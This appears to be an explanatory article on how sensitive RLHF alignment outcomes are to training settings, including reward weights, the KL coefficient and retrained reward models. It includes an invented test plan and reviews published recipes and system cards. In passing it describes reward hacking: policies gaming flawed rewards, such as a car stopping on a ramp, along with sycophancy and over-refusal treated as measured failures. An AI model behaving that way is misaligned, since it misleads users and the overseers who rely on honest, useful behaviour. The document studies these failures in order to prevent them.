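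The developer scores the responses with every reward model, calculates Δr for the planned change, applies the formula to each prompt and averages the results. For a retrained reward model, Δr is the difference between the new and old scores, multiplied by the reward weight.

Suppose 100 sampled responses to a borderline request include 50 refusals and 50 answers. Each refusal scores one point higher on safety than each answer, and the regularization coefficient β is 0.1. Raising the safety weight by 0.02 multiplies the odds of refusing by 1.22, so the estimated refusal rate rises from 50% to 55%. This estimate is fairly reliable because the sample contains many responses of both kinds.

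The method fails when the new setting favors responses that the current policy rarely produces. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains extravagant flattery, and the new setting multiplies the odds of such responses by 1,000, which raises their true rate to 50%. At β = 0.01, a reward change of 0.07 is enough to do this. A sample of 100 responses from the current policy has a 90% chance of containing no extravagant flattery, which gives an estimate of 0%. If the sample contains one or more such responses, the estimate is at least 91%, so no sample of 100 can give an estimate near 50%.

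A common check is the effective sample size, which *Vision-EKIPL* (2025) defines as the square of the sum of the factors, divided by the sum of their squares. It is close to $n$ when the factors are nearly equal and close to 1 when one response dominates. In the flattery example, it is about 1.2 if the sample contains one flattering response, so the developer can see that there is a problem. But if the sample contains none, which is more likely, and the other responses' rewards don't change, the effective sample size is 100, its maximum, and the check fails to detect the problem.

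Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that an accurate estimate typically requires about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. The estimate is likely to be accurate with far more samples than that and to fail with far fewer. They also found that the sample variance does not reliably show whether the estimate has converged.

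This puts quite an abrupt limit on how large a change the method can handle. Suppose the scores on one reward follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, and β is 0.01. Raising that reward's weight by 0.05 gives a KL divergence of about 3.1, so the method needs roughly 23 responses per prompt. Raising it by 0.10 gives a divergence of 12.5 and requires about 270,000 responses per prompt. At β = 0.1, a few responses per prompt would be enough for either change.

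The rule can underestimate how many samples are needed for a rare behavior. In the flattery example, the overall KL divergence is 2.8, which gives an estimate of about 16 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis's separate rule for estimating the probability of one particular event gives about 1,000.

A developer can also estimate the effect of many settings without training any policy by reweighting responses from the reference model by exp(r/β). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of this approach for tasks with checkable answers. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, moving most of the policy's probability to successes takes on the order of $1/p$ samples. Training longer on the same saved responses can't supply responses that were never sampled.

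If the optimal policy would give the saved responses a total probability of $c$, the best policy restricted to them falls short of the optimum by exactly β ln(1/c). At β = 0.01, missing responses that make up half of the optimal policy's probability creates a shortfall of only 0.007 units of reward. The estimated reward can therefore be almost correct even when the estimated behavior is badly wrong.

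A small β worsens these problems because it makes the exponential average more sensitive to rare high rewards, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. Training that reuses responses from an older policy has a similar weakness. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes how a few tokens to which the older policy assigned low probability can receive very large factors and dominate an update.

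Even with enough samples, reweighting estimates the optimum for the new setting rather than the result of an actual training run. For small changes, reweighting reduces to the covariance formula, which overstated the shifts that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured. A developer can partly correct for this by retraining once at a nearby setting and finding the β that makes the formula match the observed change.

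### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Parameter averaging lets a developer try many reward weights with one training run per reward. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from one model, fine-tune a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters. To approximate a safety weight of 0.6, a developer would multiply the safety model's parameters by 0.6 and the helpfulness model's by 0.4, then add them. The result is a single model, so generating text takes no more compute than usual.

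A neural network is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good models may not produce a good model. Rame and colleagues argue that averaging works when the models remain close to a shared pretrained starting point, and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch. They assume that the averaged model's score on each reward is at least the average of the separate models' scores.

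One test of averaging used LLaMA-7B on two summarization tasks, each with two reward models. It compared the trade-offs available from averaging with those from models trained on mixed rewards, using the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Averaging was slightly worse than retraining on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

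This comparison covers the whole range of trade-offs, but a sensitivity test requires the averaged and trained models to match at each weight. The two sets of models could offer the same trade-offs even if an average with 60% of the safety model behaves like a policy trained with a safety weight of 0.7. A developer would then misjudge how much a change from 0.60 to 0.65 matters.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a simple example in which averaging fails. A model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

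$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), but with equal weights the combined reward is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls off four times as steeply in $y$ as the first. The average also gives the wrong sensitivity. Near equal weights, raising the first reward's weight by 0.01 moves the best $y$ by 0.013 but the average's $y$ by 0.020. When the first reward's weight is 0.9, the same increase moves the best $y$ by 0.047, while the average's $y$ still moves by 0.020.

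Xie and colleagues solve this by averaging models trained on mixtures of the rewards. In the example, they train one model with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and another with 0.6 and 0.4. The average of the two models' best points is about (2, −0.58), very close to the true answer. To approximate a first weight of 0.55, a developer would take 75% from the model trained at 0.6 and 25% from the one trained at 0.4.

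They applied this to Llama 2 7B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a measure of the range of trade-offs, where higher is better, their method scored 1.24, compared with 1.06 for averaging models trained on single rewards and 1.08 for mixing the logits of separately trained models. The results table for this task omits models retrained at each weight, so it shows that the new averages earn more reward but not that they behave as retrained models would. In a separate question-answering test, their averages came close to models trained on mixed rewards and sometimes beat them.

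Merging models that were each trained on a single reward is a particularly risky way to study refusals. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) notes that the merged model can do poorly on every goal when the separate models differ widely. A policy trained only on harmlessness may refuse nearly everything, and one trained only on helpfulness may refuse nothing. For a planned safety weight of 0.50, a developer could instead average models trained at 0.40 and 0.60, which would be much more similar to each other. The developer should also train one model at 0.50, because the averages might miss an abrupt change in behavior between the two weights.

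### Using smaller models as stand-ins

A smaller model can be trained repeatedly across a range of settings, but its behavior may respond differently to the same change. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies with nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic control and blood-sugar management. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With four of the nine rewards, behavior changed sharply at a certain size and the true reward dropped, so results from smaller networks would have been misleading.

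In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward was average speed. Policies with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other drivers a little. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept average speed high but left the car's passengers stuck. Testing the reward only on small networks would not have revealed this behavior.

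Four of the nine rewards included the right goals but gave one of them too little weight. Only one of these four, which underpenalized lane changes, led to a sharp drop in the true reward as the networks grew. Another put too little weight on smooth movement in the Atari game. Larger networks caused no such drop there, but the true reward rose and then fell with longer training. Testing only one kind of scaling can therefore miss a problem that another would reveal.

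These were small networks for control tasks, so four in nine isn't an estimate of how often language models will do the same. But the result shows that a smooth trend across small models can't rule out a sudden change in a larger one.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang varied λ in two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, trained on the same preference data. The table shows the models' win rates on Arena-Hard and their scores out of 10 for the second turn of a conversation on MT-Bench.

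| λ | Arena-Hard, 1.5B | Arena-Hard, 7B | Second turn, 1.5B | Second turn, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 30.5% | 6.13 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 14.8% | 45.1% | 6.59 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 16.3% | 50.8% | 6.54 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 50.3% | 6.68 | 5.58 |

The smaller model's results correctly predicted that Arena-Hard scores would level off around λ = 1.5, but not that the larger model's second-turn score would fall by almost 2 points between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. The decline may have occurred because the preference data contained only single-turn conversations, but both models were trained on that data, so this does not by itself explain why the smaller model's results failed to predict it. The sweep changed λ without retraining and used one trained model per size, so it provides only suggestive evidence about the effect of retraining at a new β.

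Tests on a small model can also show harm that doesn't occur with a larger one. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, halving β hurt policies trained with small reward models but helped those trained with larger ones. Li, Woo and colleagues trained two models with a low weight on a flawed reward, which ruined only the smaller model.

A developer can test settings on a model of the same size by training only part of it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a single layer added to Qwen2.5-7B in 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 35 minutes for full fine-tuning. They suggest using this method to choose settings before fine-tuning the full model. The table shows Arena-Hard scores for two learning rates and two values of β.

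| Learning rate | β | Added layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 33.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 45.1% | 46.7% |
| 0.000005 | 0.01 | 38.3% | 31.0% |
| 0.000005 | 0.005 | 39.9% | 9.7% |

The added layer and full fine-tuning both did best with the lower learning rate and β = 0.005, so the added layer was useful for finding the best setting. However, its results poorly predicted how sensitive the fully fine-tuned model was to β. At the lower learning rate, halving β raised the score by 11.9 points with the added layer and by 1.2 points with full fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, halving β raised the score by 1.6 points with the added layer but lowered it by 21.3 points with full fine-tuning.

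## From a test budget to a release decision

Small models can show which settings deserve attention, but they don't reliably predict exactly how a large model will respond to a new setting. The plan below uses 30 small training runs to choose settings for one large model. All of its numbers, including the results, are invented.

### The plan

The developer's chosen recipe has a safety weight of 0.50, a helpfulness weight of 0.50 and a KL coefficient β of 0.05. Six runs repeat this recipe with different seeds, to measure run-to-run variation. The other 24 runs form a factorial design that gives each of three settings two values:

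- The safety weight is 0.45 or 0.55, which is 10% below or above the chosen value. The helpfulness weight makes up the rest.
- β is 0.033 or 0.075, the chosen value divided or multiplied by 1.5.
- The safety reward model is the original or a version retrained on new comparisons.

This makes eight combinations with three runs each. Every run with the retrained reward model uses the same copy, so the results apply to that copy and not to the new comparisons in general.

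Before training anything, the developer writes down two kinds of tolerance. The first is a set of ceilings for the released model, which are 6% for harmful compliance, 8% for over-refusal and 10% for sycophancy, measured as the share of users' mistakes that the model endorses. The second applies to the change in a behavior between the two values of a setting. The developer calls this effect flat if its whole 95% interval lies within 2 points of zero, steep if the whole interval lies more than 4 points from zero, and unresolved otherwise. A developer who set these limits after seeing the results could easily pick ones that a favorite recipe passes.

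Here are the averages for each combination, with the chosen recipe in the last row.

| Safety weight | β | Reward model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.075 | Original | 5.1% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.45 | 0.033 | Original | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.075 | Original | 3.9% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.033 | Original | 3.3% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.075 | Retrained | 4.9% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
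| 0.45 | 0.033 | Retrained | 4.4% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.075 | Retrained | 3.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.55 | 0.033 | Retrained | 3.1% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | Original | 4.2% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The standard deviation between runs in the same group, pooled over all nine groups, is 1 point for harmful compliance, 2 for over-refusal and 1.5 for sycophancy.

### Reading the results

The safety weight has little effect on sycophancy. Averaged over the other settings, raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 1.6.

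It raises average over-refusal sharply, from 4.6% to 11.5%, a difference of 6.9 points with an interval from 5.2 to 8.6. In the chosen recipe with the original reward model, over-refusal is 4.4% at a weight of 0.45, 5.0% at 0.50 and 11.2% at 0.55, so most of the increase seems to come above 0.50.

β and the reward model interact. With the original reward model, lowering β raises sycophancy from 7.8% to 8.4%. With the retrained one, it raises sycophancy from 8.6% to 17.3%. The difference between those two effects is 8.1 points, with an interval from 5.6 to 10.6. Perhaps the annotators behind the new comparisons preferred replies that avoided contradicting upset users, and a weaker KL penalty let the policy make more of that preference.

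Some effects remain unresolved. Lowering β raises over-refusal by 0.6 points on average, but the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3. The developer can't conclude that lowering β has little or no effect just because the interval includes zero.

In published sweeps, some coefficient changes barely affect performance and others affect it a lot, sometimes within one training recipe. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains search agents with a penalty and a reward for how well they judge their own progress. Performance was stable when the reward's coefficient was 0.5 and the penalty's was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With the reward's coefficient at 0.2 and the penalty's at 0.8, the validation score peaked at 55.5 and then fell to 42.6 by the end of training. A table of best scores would have hidden most of that drop, so a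 sweep should also report final scores.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) also provides an example for refusals. It tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the policy's divergence below 6 during training, because false refusals rose steeply above that.

### Choosing a setting in a flat region

The chosen recipe stays within all three ceilings, but over-refusal starts to rise just above its safety reward weight of 0.50. If the safety reward's influence is 5% stronger in the large run, the effect would be the same as a weight of 0.525. Over-refusal would then reach 8.1%, just over the ceiling, assuming it rises linearly between 0.50 and 0.55. With a weight of 0.475, the same error would raise the effective weight only to 0.499, where over-refusal is still flat. Lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.475 should raise harmful compliance by about 0.3 points, from 4.2% to 4.5%. The developer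 accepts that increase and chooses 0.475.

The retrained reward model lowers harmful compliance by only 0.2 points on average, well within the noise, and makes the recipe fragile at low β. The developer therefore keeps the original reward model and leaves β at 0.05, since raising or lowering β from there barely changes sycophancy. If the new comparisons were needed for another reason, a β of 0.075 would be safer.

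Choosing the setting with the best score on one test can be a mistake. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) trains a model to detect photos and masks used to fool face recognition. It varies β around the chosen value of 0.1 and reports error rates on one familiar dataset and two unfamiliar ones.

| β | CelebA-Spoof (familiar) | LCC-FASD (unfamiliar) | MSU-MFSD (unfamiliar) |
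|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.5% | 28.0% | 43.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 27.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 28.5% | 42.8% |

A β of 0.2 did best on the familiar data but worse than 0.1 on both other datasets. The researchers attribute the weaker result at 0.04 to drift toward answers that please the judge, but that can't explain why a stronger penalty did almost as badly on MSU-MFSD. They repeated only the best configuration with three seeds, so chance may account for some of these gaps. Still, this is a good format for a small sensitivity report because it includes values on both sides of the chosen one, tests outside the training setting, and repeats.

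Publishing the range over which changing a coefficient has little effect helps the next user of a recipe. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports such ranges for the coefficients in a reward model's loss. One coefficient works well from 0.01 to 0.1, but accuracy falls at 0.2. A developer who knows only that the default works might not expect trouble from doubling the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2. These figures are for accuracy on mathematical reasoning, not for refusals.

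### A predicted range for the large model

No small run used a safety weight of 0.475, so the developer averages the original reward model's results at 0.45 and 0.50. A 95% range for a single new run has to cover both the uncertainty in that average and the variation between runs. The developer records these ranges before training the large model.

| Behavior | Ceiling | Predicted range | Large model |
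|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 6% | 2.4% to 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Over-refusal | 8% | 0.4% to 9.0% | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy | 10% | 4.8% to 11.3% | 7.2% |

All three ranges extend past their ceilings, so the small runs alone can't justify a release. The large model has to stay within each ceiling in its own measurements, with enough prompts that sampling error doesn't determine whether it passes.

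The predicted ranges help catch surprises. Here, the large model passes every ceiling, but its harmful compliance is below the predicted range. This may be an improvement, since a larger model may recognize more harmful requests. It could also mean that the judge counts cut-off answers as refusals, or that the safety reward has more influence than planned. To find out, the developer reads a sample of the responses, scores them with another judge and checks each reward's share of the variation in the training logs. These checks might show that the low rate comes from blanket refusals on a topic that the over-refusal test barely covers, which the ceilings missed.

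A result outside the range should prompt an investigation rather than automatic rejection. Even if the predictions are right, three independent 95% ranges will produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. The ranges are also calculated as if model size made no difference. A developer with records from earlier releases can improve them by measuring how much large models' results usually differed from those of their small counterparts, then shifting and widening the ranges to match.

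Written limits also help developers resist pressure to launch. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some users to test models before release. But its announcement set no numerical limits for such problems, which makes it easier to argue for releasing a popular model that scores badly.

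### Is this too expensive?

The objection that testing takes too much compute is stronger than the phrase "small-model runs" suggests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, gives enough detail for a rough estimate. With improved software, the reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took 6 days. On the 72 GPUs listed for that model, this is about 10,000 GPU-hours. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 224 GPUs for 750 steps. The report gives about 1,000 seconds per step for a typical run, which implies a total of roughly 47,000 GPU-hours. Thirty full runs of the 7-billion-parameter model would therefore take more than six times as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter run they were meant to inform.

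The Olmo team also found reinforcement learning experiments too long and expensive to test every dataset and algorithm choice. They trained on individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested new algorithms mainly on mathematics, and occasionally trained on the full mixture. They then reused the smaller model's mixture for the larger one because they lacked the time and compute to develop another. This is a sensible way to build a capable model, but it leaves the effect of these choices on refusals largely untested.

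A smaller version of the plan would use models with 1 billion parameters and a quarter as many steps. If compute scales in proportion to model size and number of steps, 30 runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of what the large run takes. Evaluation would add to this. The Olmo team spent 10% to 20% of their compute on evaluation while developing the 7-billion-parameter recipe.

Shorter runs can miss improvements or declines that appear later in training. In the same report, the team later continued the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 steps to 2,300, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the reinforcement learning data covered only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. At least one combination should therefore run to full length.

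The better reply to the cost objection is that the developer needs only a few large-model checks if they target the steep directions. In the invented plan, the developer would train one more large model, with a safety weight of 0.55. Based on the small runs, over-refusal should be about 6.5 points higher there than at 0.475. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a 6.5-point change would probably be visible. A 2-point change would not be, so a large run in a flat direction would reveal very little. The developer can also skip the combination of low β and the retrained reward model, because the release won't use it.

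This approach can still miss a direction that is steep only in the large model, as happened with some of the control tasks Pan and colleagues studied. One more large run that changes several flat settings at once would partly check for this. If behavior stays within the predicted ranges, the developer has some evidence that those directions are flat at both sizes, though two effects could have canceled each other.

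In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the strength of the new regularizer, like β, needed tuning when a reward model scored the responses, but one untuned value worked for all the reasoning experiments. This suggests that a developer with a limited test budget should use it to test rewards that come from preferences or judges.

### What open training recipes disclose

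Outsiders can check a recipe's sensitivity only if they know its settings, and open developers publish many of them. *Olmo 3* reports a β of 5 for all three of its DPO runs. Its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, so for a 500-token response, a β of 5 acts like 0.01 in the standard formula, where 0.1 is usual. The β value is therefore misleading unless the equation is given with it. The team varied the learning rate and the amount of preference data and kept everything else fixed, including β.

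Their reinforcement learning recipe has no KL penalty. The report states that removing it doesn't cause over-optimization or instability, but this part of the report doesn't compare safety scores with and without the penalty. The team did measure how much evaluation scores vary when they repeat a test on the same model. The average standard deviation ranges from about 0.2 points on a test of factual recall to 1.5 on a set of difficult science questions. These figures don't cover safety tests or variation between training runs.

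NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives several reward coefficients. In training the model that judges responses, a formatting error lowers the reward by 10, and each point of error in ranking two responses lowers it by 1. When the chat model then learns from those judgments, rewards for shorter reasoning and shorter answers each have a coefficient of 0.5. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn a further 0.5 if the response's quality score is near the top of its group. NVIDIA reports that responses became 30% less wordy without losing accuracy. The sections on reinforcement learning include no results for coefficients of 0.4 or 0.6, and they give no KL coefficient.

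The larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was trained on 21 environments at once, including one meant to reduce over-refusal and another meant to improve resistance to jailbreaks. Training on a single environment caused severe regressions elsewhere, which suggests that the mixture matters a great deal, but the reinforcement learning section doesn't give the weight of each environment. It reports the number of prompts per step and responses per prompt. Outsiders need these numbers to repeat the run but can't tell from them how much influence the two safety environments had.

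*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) observes that most published recipes show what a mixture of datasets adds, but not the contribution of each dataset. It trains five add-ons for one model, each on a single dataset, and compares each with the original model. It computes error bars by resampling the test tasks, not by repeating the training.

Other papers disclose their settings but report no repeat runs, or show all their runs only in an appendix. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) lists KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 for one of its methods, with a single seed per setting. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) plots every run of its large sweeps in an appendix, and some of those runs level off early or oscillate. The main text shows the runs with the highest reward gains and smooth curves, so someone who read only the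 main text would underestimate how much the results depend on the settings.

Full disclosure makes outside testing possible. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, retrained Olmo 3's fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning stages, with β again at 5. The same materials would support a sensitivity test. But a list of coefficients may not be enough to reproduce a recipe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained the earlier OLMo 2 and found from the developer's published log that the original run had summed the fine-tuning loss, whereas the code version used for the retraining averaged it by default. A developer who wants others to repeat a recipe should therefore release the exact command, the code version and the logs along with the coefficients.

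### What system cards disclose

The largest commercial developers publish system cards, which describe a model's training briefly and its test results at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before wider internal use. The card's section on data and training says the model learns to reason through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the reward weights, the KL coefficient or any results from varying them.

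Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A slightly lower effective weight on safety could produce that pattern, and so could new data or a different base model. The section on the training process doesn't give the settings that would help distinguish these causes. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots of the model.

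Google publishes shorter model cards, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes as meant to provide essential information on the models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. The description doesn't mention sensitivity to training settings, though this could count as a known limitation.

Users can't tell from tests of a finished model whether the next minor update, trained with slightly different settings, is likely to behave the same way. A developer has good commercial reasons to keep its coefficients private, but it could publish sensitivity results without disclosing them. A statement such as "Raising the safety weight from 10% below our setting to 10% above it added 7 points of over-refusal" reveals neither the weight nor the reward model. Outside reviewers could ask for such statements. The Centre for AI Security and Safety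 at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, already compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability.

### What safety frameworks ask for

Safety frameworks mostly address whether a model is capable enough to cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists three core components for such frameworks: identifying dangerous capability levels, testing whether a model has reached them, and preparing mitigations. Its overview doesn't include a test of how the model's behavior responds to changes in training settings.

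Anthropic's card says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The card's introduction describes the framework as a record of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and it mentions no requirement for sensitivity results. These summaries are too short to establish whether the full framework, the California law or the EU code contains one. A developer could test sensitivity voluntarily, for example by repeating a safety evaluation on models trained with a slightly lower safety weight and reporting whether the mitigation still works.
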